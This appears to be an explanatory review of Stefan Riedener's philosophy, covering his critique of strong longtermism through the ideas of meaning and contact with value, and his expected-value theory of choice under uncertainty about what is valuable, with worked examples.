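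Riedener concludes that a life is meaningful, at least in part, to the extent that it promotes valuable things whose value, or the grounds of that value, manifest the person living it. Roughly, something manifests you if it actualises your dispositions, including your values, talents and character. Imani's love of music and her loyalty to friends manifest Djamila's devotion, but they manifest Egan's wish to make the world happier only faintly, much as a sculpture manifests its sculptor more than the patron who paid for the clay.

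People who fund AI safety for the sake of the far future are in something like Egan's position. If their money helps bring about a marvellous life in a million years, that life will manifest their foresight only slightly, because countless other causes will also have shaped what makes it good. Riedener compares them to Neanderthals, whose lives surely gained more meaning from the warmth they gave their own children than from our enjoyment of classical music. Likewise, if we do nothing and a contemporary dies, the death reflects on us much more than the death or non-existence of someone in the far future.

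Riedener developed the idea of manifestation with the philosopher Adam Lovett. Lovett and Riedener (2024), in *Commonsense morality and contact with value*, explain it with salt, which is disposed to dissolve in water. When it dissolves, it manifests its solubility. If you then drink the water and throw up, the solubility has helped cause that too, but your vomiting doesn't manifest it. They say that you are in contact with a value when it manifests your dispositions or when your experience manifests the value. From this they derive two principles:

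- Reactive: contact with a value amplifies the reasons that the value gives you.
- Proactive: you have reason to put yourself in contact with good things and to avoid contact with bad ones.

They use these principles to explain several ordinary duties. A careless driver who breaks a cyclist's leg has a special reason to pay for the treatment, because the injury manifests the driver's carelessness, but no special reason to help with the cyclist's troubled marriage, which does not manifest it. In *Touching the Good*, Lovett and Riedener (2025) apply the same account to friendships, keepsakes and personal projects, and suggest that it also explains how we discount for distance in time.

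I think only the proactive principle helps much against strong longtermism. If I have never affected a particular Ukrainian, I have no more contact with her suffering than with the suffering of someone in a million years, so the reactive principle doesn't strengthen my reason to help either of them. But helping her would put me in closer contact with something good than helping the distant person would, so the proactive principle gives me an extra reason to help her. The principle doesn't show that this reason could outweigh the interests of 10^15 people.

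Lovett and Riedener's *The Good Life as the Life in Touch with the Good* is also hard to reconcile with the chapter's assumption that welfare does not reduce to any single good. They argue that the only basic good in anyone's life is contact with things that are good in themselves. The argument about authenticity probably still works without the assumption, since the things worth being in contact with might still be many and unknown. But we would then know in general terms what makes far future lives good, and Riedener would have to rely on his claim that such general knowledge is not enough.

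### Self-indulgence and large numbers

If I help one person instead of another because it makes my own life more authentic or meaningful, I may seem to be thinking too much about myself. Riedener replies that even self-centred reasons can limit what morality may demand. He connects this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's work on integrity, and with Marx's idea that workers become alienated when they have no real connection with what they produce.

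He also denies that such reasons have to be self-centred. In his example, Kaya is a gifted young politician in Eritrea who wants to improve the country's schools. She could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating her income to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms. She may stay in politics out of commitment to her fellow Eritreans and to girls' education, without thinking about the meaning of her own life. Riedener finds that choice admirable, at least if the alternative would not do vastly more good.

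Strong longtermists will say that the difference in numbers is vast. If we count far future people a hundred thousand times less than contemporaries, the 10^15 people in the argument still weigh as much as ten billion contemporaries, over 200 times the population of Ukraine. Riedener accepts that no fixed discount can solve this, because a longtermist can always suppose a larger future. He claims instead that "at some point, in some contexts", contemporaries have lexical priority, meaning their interests come first however many far future people are at stake.

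Riedener argues for caring less about the far future by looking at whole lives. Suppose Kaya lets the far future decide her job, her spare time, her vote, and even whether to tell small lies. She considers schools and racism only to break ties. Riedener thinks this would cut her off from almost everything she can appreciate or directly influence, and that morality cannot demand such a life. He also says it isn't the life she has most reason to live. He thinks that saving quadrillions of contemporaries would outweigh almost any competing concern if she could somehow do it fairly directly, so his objection is not that helping others asks too much.

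The argument about whole lives shows that Kaya should keep a substantial part of her life for nearer concerns, but it doesn't show which decisions belong to that part. If she has already spent twenty years on Eritrean schools, giving her next donation to AI safety will hardly make her life inauthentic. It is also unclear how the argument applies to the United States, since a government doesn't have a life that could be meaningful or alienated. Riedener could appeal to the lives of officials and citizens, but a treasury can move a billion dollars from Ukraine to AI safety without alienating many of them from what they care about.

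### Familiar futures and the survival of the species

Far future lives might resemble ours, even if they probably won't. Riedener considers a one-in-ten-thousand chance that, if humanity survives, our descendants will live much as we do. The expected number of people like us is then still 10^11. He answers that longtermists would have to change their emphasis if they relied on such cases, that even small changes in our way of life can greatly alter what is good for us, and that the argument about meaning would stand anyway. But longtermists could change their emphasis and still be right. The chance of a familiar future would also have to be under about one in 23 million before the expected number fell below the population of Ukraine, and I doubt that anyone can be so confident about the far future. In these cases, the reasons to care less depend almost entirely on the argument about meaning.

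Another objection is that we can foresee so little that the long-term effects of our options nearly always cancel out. Strong longtermists could then live much as other people do, and the worry about alienation would disappear. Riedener points out that almost anyone can try to earn more and give the money to AI safety, so if such gifts are exceptionally good, the long-term stakes are almost never equal. He also thinks it would be alienating to regard everything we ordinarily care about only as a tie-breaker, even if our outward lives stayed the same.

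Riedener also partly agrees with the common view that few things are more meaningful than protecting humanity's future. The flourishing of our species may have a value that does not reduce to the welfare of individuals, and we might appreciate that value and contribute to it quite directly. A scientist who made advanced AI safe could see humanity's survival as a result of her own skill and care, even if she could not imagine what people would do with it. But Riedener doubts that this value is great enough to override all nearer concerns. The future seemed overwhelmingly important because it contained so many people, whereas the value of the species' flourishing does not depend on how many there are.

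Riedener discusses other reasons to care about the future in his 2025 introduction to a symposium on longtermism in the journal *Moral Philosophy and Politics*. One contributor, Richard Friedrich Runge, argues from an Aristotelian account of virtue that good human reasoning must allow the species to last, and so must respond to distant threats. Another, Rex Lee, holds that we wrong people by bringing them into existence without their consent and owe them compensation, though we owe less to distant generations. Neither view requires us to maximise total welfare. Riedener also allows in the introduction that longtermism may change our justifications more than our actions, whereas in the chapter he stresses how much it would change in practice.

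### What Riedener concludes

Riedener rejects only the strongest form of longtermism. He finds it plausible that we should spend far more on the long-term future than we do now, partly because so many people may live in it. But he thinks that in many situations we ought to act for the sake of our contemporaries, even when a longtermist action has better expected results. In his opening example, this implies that the United States should invest more in AI safety and also make helping Ukraine a priority, simply for the sake of the Ukrainians. He admits that it is hard to say how to balance the two.

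### Responses

No leading longtermist seems to have published a reply to the chapter, but it did attract responses in an essay contest that the Effective Altruism Forum ran with the book's editors. EA Forum's *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition* (2025) lists one by Simran Puri, posted in October 2025. According to *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners*, the contest drew 67 entries and its judges included MacAskill and Greaves. Puri's essay did not win a prize.

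Puri thinks that longtermists can easily escape Riedener's argument. They can hold that welfare consists in pleasure or satisfied desires, or that basic goods persist while their forms change. People now socialise over video calls, which early humans could not have imagined, but they still need company. Puri therefore looks for the problem in temporal neutrality, the principle that good and bad things matter equally whenever they occur. To accept it, we have to step outside our own lives and relationships, from which we get many of our moral reasons. Puri argues that longtermists then struggle to explain how we can tell what we ought to do, why it binds us and why we should be moved to do it.

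This version does not depend on Riedener's assumptions about welfare and the future, but it applies to every impartial moral theory, as Puri acknowledges. It also makes it harder to explain why we should care about strangers in distant countries, and Riedener assumes that we should when he rejects the appeal to kinship. A longtermist can reply that we may have a duty even if we find it alienating. Puri accepts that alienation is only one reason against longtermism and that it does not show longtermism to be false.

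Ben Yeoh, another entrant on the EA Forum list, connects the chapter with the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. If helping people now and safeguarding the far future are on a par, we can reasonably commit ourselves to either, however large the future is. That would avoid the need for lexical priority, but it would support a weaker conclusion than Riedener's. He thinks that we often ought to put our contemporaries first, whereas parity would leave the United States free to help Ukraine or not.

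## How to choose when unsure what is valuable: "Uncertain Values"

People who follow the dispute over the far future may end up unsure whether future people count as much as people alive today, but they must still decide where to donate. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener asks how to evaluate options under such uncertainty. He develops his answer using small cases and does not apply it to population ethics or the far future.

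In one of these cases, Raphael has a single pill, which can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey, Baldwin. It is better to help Martha on a speciesist axiology and Baldwin on a non-speciesist one, and Raphael is unsure which is true. If the speciesist axiology is true, then in one sense it is better to help Martha. But we can also ask which option is better given Raphael's uncertainty, as we would if he had a pill that might cure Martha's headache or might kill her. Giving her that pill would be reckless even if it turned out to be a painkiller. Riedener uses "m-value", short for "meta-value", to mean how good an option is in this second sense, given both factual and axiological uncertainty. In his doctoral thesis he called it "u-value".

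Under Expected Value Maximisation (EVM), one option is m-better than another if and only if it has the higher expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, we multiply its value on each axiology by the probability of that axiology and add up the results.

### Why the scale matters

Riedener gives no numbers for Raphael's choice, so the ones below are only illustrative. Raphael's credence (degree of belief) is 0.8 in the speciesist axiology and 0.2 in the other.

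| Option | Value if speciesism is true (0.8) | Value if it is false (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Martha | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Help Baldwin | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Helping Baldwin is m-better, although Raphael thinks it is probably worse. If we divide both values on the non-speciesist axiology by ten, Baldwin's relief is still ten times as good as Martha's, so that axiology's ranking of the options doesn't change. But the expected value of helping Martha is now 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, and that of helping Baldwin is only 0.2. Helping Martha is now m-better because of a change that neither axiology, taken alone, gives us any reason to make or resist.

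EVM therefore requires intertheoretic comparisons, which relate a difference in value on one axiology to a difference in value on another. A rival view, My Favourite Theory, doesn't need them. It holds that Raphael should follow the axiology he finds most probable, and so help Martha whichever scale is used. But he would then have to help Martha even if his credences were 0.51 and 0.49 and Baldwin were in agony.

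### Objections to asking the question

Some philosophers think we should not be guided by m-value at all. Suppose you believe that eating a steak is probably better than eating a vegan meal, but you choose the vegan meal because killing animals would be terrible if you were wrong. You then seem to care more about m-value as such than about animals. Michael Smith called a similar concern with doing whatever is right a "fetish", and Brian Weatherson concluded that it would be perverse to turn down the steak.

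Riedener replies that if such a motive is bad, EVM can include it among an option's bad features. Perhaps ideal people would not have this motive, but the theory is for people who are unsure what is valuable. A rule of always acting on what we directly care about gives no help when we are torn, and could lead us to risk a catastrophe just to avoid this motive. The objection also seems to misdescribe Raphael, who can care directly about both Martha's pain and Baldwin's and use m-value only to weigh them.

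Elizabeth Harman objects that a member of a Mafia family who is certain he must kill innocent people for the family's sake is still to blame for doing so. She infers that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what we ought to do, even in the sense of "ought" that depends on our own point of view. Riedener doubts that people are always to blame for acting on false moral beliefs, since someone can study population ethics very carefully and still get it wrong. His better reply is that Raphael is trying to do good, not to avoid blame, and telling him to follow the true axiology doesn't help him do that.

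Riedener also addresses a possible regress. If we need a theory of m-value because we are unsure about axiology, we seem to need a further theory because we are unsure about m-value. He answers that a rule can guide us even if we aren't certain of it. People can follow the advice to eat 0.8 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight while suspecting that the right figure is 0.7 or 0.9. He compares thinking about m-value to gathering evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good proved raises the expected value of our choices if it has no downside and might change what we do. Riedener acknowledges that this comparison already assumes something like EVM one level up, but he thinks a critic who rejects it would have to doubt the point of any reflection.

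### The theorem

Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, argued for EVM from a mathematical theorem, and the book extends that argument. It uses four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in the theory of choice under risk. They concern prospects, which are outcomes with probabilities attached:

- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
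- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and C is better than the same lottery with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between them is worse than B.

The Pareto Condition links m-value to the axiologies. It applies to two prospects when each axiology has the same probability under both. If the prospects are equally good on every axiology with nonzero probability, they are equally m-good. If one prospect is at least as good on all of them and better on some, it is m-better.

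According to the Expected Value Theorem, if all the axiologies satisfy the four axioms, and m-value satisfies both the axioms and the Pareto Condition, then options rank by

p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

where p₁ is the probability of the first axiology and V₁ is the option's expected value on it.

The proof begins by assigning a number to every pair of an axiology and an outcome, such as "speciesism is true and Baldwin is relieved". The axioms guarantee that the numbers can be chosen so that their probability-weighted averages reproduce the m-value ranking. The Pareto Condition ensures that the same numbers reproduce the ranking on each axiology. The numbers are fixed once a single zero and unit are chosen for all the axiologies, as temperatures are once we choose Celsius or Fahrenheit. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar theorem in 1955 to argue for utilitarianism, with people in place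 of axiologies and the good of society in place of m-value.

The theorem requires m-value to rank some very odd options, such as pressing a demon's button that helps an animal if all welfare counts and a human if only human welfare counts. Riedener thinks a theory of m-value ought to cover such options because they are at least conceivable.

If the axioms hold, the rivals to EVM fail. Suppose two options are equally good on the most probable axiology, but one is better on another axiology that might be true. My Favourite Theory ranks them equal, which violates the Pareto Condition. Johan Gustafsson, who reviewed Riedener's book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in December 2024, had earlier worked with Olle Torpman on a version of the theory that avoids this problem by letting the other axiologies break ties. But then no gain on a less probable axiology could make up for even the slightest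 chance of a loss on the most probable one, which violates Continuity. Gustafsson and Torpman could keep their version by rejecting Continuity, so the theorem doesn't refute it by itself.

Independence rules out aversion to risk across axiologies. In Riedener's example, two axiologies are equally probable. Outcome X is worth nothing on the first and 31 on the second, while Y is worth 30 on the first and nothing on the second. A cautious person might count the square root of an option's expected value on each axiology, so that large values matter less. She would rank X slightly above Y but prefer a coin toss between them to either, because the toss is worth about 15 whichever axiology is true. By Independence, if X is better than Y, then X for certain is better than an even chance of X or Y. Riedener finds this thought compelling but admits that the example could instead be used to argue against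 Independence. A person who wants a hedge against being wrong about morality could use it that way.

### What a comparison means

Riedener thinks that if someone claims saving Edward is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte, we do not know what they mean unless they explain the number. Comparisons between axiologies are even harder to understand, so he offers a definition of them, the "prospect-explication". Under this definition, a difference in value on one axiology is nine times as great as a difference on another if it counts nine times as much, at equal probabilities, in determining which options are m-better.

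Suppose the facts about m-value are such that helping Martha and helping Baldwin would be equally m-good if the non-speciesist axiology had a probability of 0.1. Then

0.9 × speciesist stake = 0.1 × non-speciesist stake

so the non-speciesist stake is nine times as great. This is the scale in the table, where the stakes are 1 − 0 = 1 and 10 − 1 = 9. On the reduced scale, the tie would come at a probability of about 0.53.

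Andrew Sepielli objected that this kind of definition assumes that we should maximise expected value. Riedener replies that most of the argument for EVM rests on the axioms, which already exclude My Favourite Theory and aversion to risk. The definition adds only that no axiology gets a constant extra weight beyond its probability and the size of its stakes. He is largely right, but this last part of EVM is still true by definition. If someone holds that the non-speciesist stake is nine times as great but deserves only half its weight, Riedener has to say that they really mean 4.5 times. This is harmless unless there is another way to measure the stakes, in which case the definition settles a real moral question by choice of words.

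EVM still rules out a lot under this definition, because one known tie determines many other verdicts. Suppose the tie at 0.1 holds, Raphael's credence in the non-speciesist axiology is 0.2, and the pill has an even chance of working on Baldwin. Helping Baldwin is then worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as helping Martha, so Raphael must treat the two options as equally m-good.

### What makes a comparison correct

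Even with a definition, there may be no true comparisons between axiologies. John Broome thinks most axiologies have no common unit. He likens averaging total wellbeing and wellbeing per person to averaging a distance and a speed.

Riedener answers with an extreme case. Suppose you are 99 percent confident that all welfare counts and 1 percent confident that only human welfare does. In one prospect, a million mammals live happily and one person suffers a hangnail. In the other, the mammals live in agony and the person is spared the hangnail. The first is surely m-better, even though it is worse on the human-only view. The example would be stronger with other credences, since a defender of My Favourite Theory would agree with this verdict. At 60 percent confidence in the human-only view, My Favourite Theory implies that we should accept the agony of a million animals to avoid a hangnail, and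 the intuition against that is still very strong.

Some comparisons therefore seem to hold, and Riedener considers several explanations of why:

- Amelia Hicks leaves the comparison to whoever is deciding. Riedener objects that we then could not criticise someone who gives enormous weight to the view that it is best for them to do as they please.
- Ted Lockhart treats the gap between the best and the worst option as equally large on every axiology. But if both pleasure and beauty have value, there seems to be more at stake than if only pleasure does. In a choice between two options with two axiologies that disagree, Lockhart's rule also always favours the more probable one, just as My Favourite Theory does.
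- Christian Tarsney appeals to facts about how valuable pleasure would be if beauty had value too. Riedener doubts that the world contains such facts about values that do not exist.
- Jacob Ross thinks an axiology also settles how strongly we should feel about good and bad things. Riedener replies that if one person feels everything five times as strongly as another, they differ in temperament, and neither need be mistaken about value.

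His own account, first published in *Utilitas* in 2019, is constructivism. A comparison is correct because we would reach it by following good norms for forming beliefs, and no further fact makes it correct. He suggests three such norms. Simplicity favours simpler sets of credences, Conservatism favours changing one's credences as little as new evidence allows, and Coherence favours credences that support one another. If you have always believed that only pleasure matters and now think beauty may matter too, all three support leaving the value of pleasure unchanged, since you had probably overlooked beauty rather than misjudged pleasure.

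In Raphael's case, Simplicity suggests that relieving Martha's headache has the same value on both axiologies, as in the table, so given his credences he should help Baldwin. Other cases are less clear, because the norms can conflict and Riedener doesn't say how to weigh them. The comparisons also depend on what you used to believe. Two people with the same evidence could end up with different comparisons because one started out caring only about pleasure and the other only about promises. Riedener points out that most theories of rational belief don't fully determine our starting points either. But observations often lead people to agree on factual questions, whereas it is hard to see what observation could settle how a promise compares with a pleasure.

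The three norms also seem to support the earlier result about extinction, in which a 1 percent credence in the total view outweighed near-certainty that only people alive today count. That calculation gave a life the same value on both axiologies, as Simplicity suggests. The result would reverse only if a life counted for less than about a thousandth as much on the total view as on the other, and none of the norms obviously supports that. Riedener also cannot ignore improbable axiologies, because a cut-off below which an axiology stops mattering would violate Continuity. He could say that the two axiologies are only roughly comparable, but the comparison would have to be very rough to change the result.

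### What a credence means

It is also unclear what it means to have a credence of exactly 0.2 in an axiology. Raphael may give weight to Baldwin's pain because he finds the non-speciesist axiology fairly probable, or because he finds it improbable but thinks a great deal is at stake if it is true. Riedener separates credences from stakes by asking for two sets of judgments. In the first, Raphael judges the options as if the axiologies had known probabilities, supposing that God had chosen the true one with a random device. These judgments reveal how he compares the stakes. In the second, he judges the options as they now seem to him, which reveals his credences.

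Suppose he judges that helping Martha and helping Baldwin would be equally m-good if the non-speciesist axiology had a known probability of 0.1. The stakes are then 1 and 9, as before. If he also judges, in his actual state of doubt, that helping Martha is exactly as m-good as giving Baldwin a pill with an even chance of working, his credence in the non-speciesist axiology must be 0.2. A second theorem shows that anyone whose judgments satisfy the axioms, and whose two sets of judgments are consistent with each other, has exactly one set of credences in this sense.

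Riedener gives an example of how someone might use this method. You are considering becoming a vegan, which would add one unit of animal welfare but cost 0.6 units of human welfare. You have a credence of 1/3 that animal and human welfare count equally and 2/3 that animal welfare counts half as much. The expected value of the change is

1/3 × (1 − 0.6) + 2/3 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 1/15

so becoming a vegan is m-better, although you think it is probably worse.

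Critics of similar definitions in decision theory object that beliefs not only guide such judgments but also shape our emotions and habits, which may conflict with them. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg add that if we define credences so that people maximise expected value, it is useless to tell people to do so. Riedener answers the first objection by saying that we should act on our considered judgments, not on prejudices that influence our behaviour. He answers the second by saying that people can still violate the axioms. This is true, but it means that EVM, read this way, is a test of consistency. Someone who coherently gives a million donkeys almost no weight passes, and we can criticise him only for having unreasonable credences or comparisons.

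### Incomparable values and the limits of the theory

Riedener finds completeness the least plausible axiom. A successful musician's life may be neither better nor worse than a successful lawyer's. If the two were exactly equal, one more good concert would make the musician's life better than the lawyer's, but it may not. Such lives are only roughly comparable, and he thinks the same is true of many axiologies.

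He therefore gives up the axiom and allows a set of scales instead of one. An option is m-better only if it has the greater expected value on every scale in the set. Suppose the non-speciesist stake is between 5 and 20 times the speciesist one. At a credence of 0.2 in non-speciesism, it is still m-better to help Baldwin, since even the smallest weighted stake, 0.2 × 5 = 1, exceeds 0.8. At a credence of 0.1, the weighted stake lies between 0.5 and 2, while the weighted speciesist stake is 0.9, so neither option is m-better. This seems to describe many moral choices more accurately, but it means that the theory often doesn't rank the options.

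The other axioms also limit the theory, because the theorem covers only axiologies that satisfy them. This excludes any axiology on which one kind of value outranks another whatever the amounts. Riedener thinks such axiologies are comparatively implausible, at least in a finite world, but that we should give some of them a little credence. He concludes that if you might reasonably accept an axiology that violates the axioms, your rankings under uncertainty may violate them too. Being unsure of the axioms is therefore enough to show that they are not general rules of rational preference. He also admits that the argument largely fails when someone is unsure whether EVM itself is true, because most of EVM's serious rivals violate the axioms.

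Riedener is even more doubtful about extending the theory from axiology to all of morality. Many apparent violations of Independence disappear if we describe outcomes in more detail. For instance, if it matters that a patient had a fair chance of treatment, we can count "dying after a fair draw" and "dying after being passed over" as different outcomes. He thinks this works for standard axiologies but faces an important problem with theories of duty. Continuity is also a problem. If killing an innocent person is wrong however much good it does, no finite number can represent how wrong it is. If we used an infinite number, even a tiny credence in the prohibition would settle every choice that might involve such a killing.
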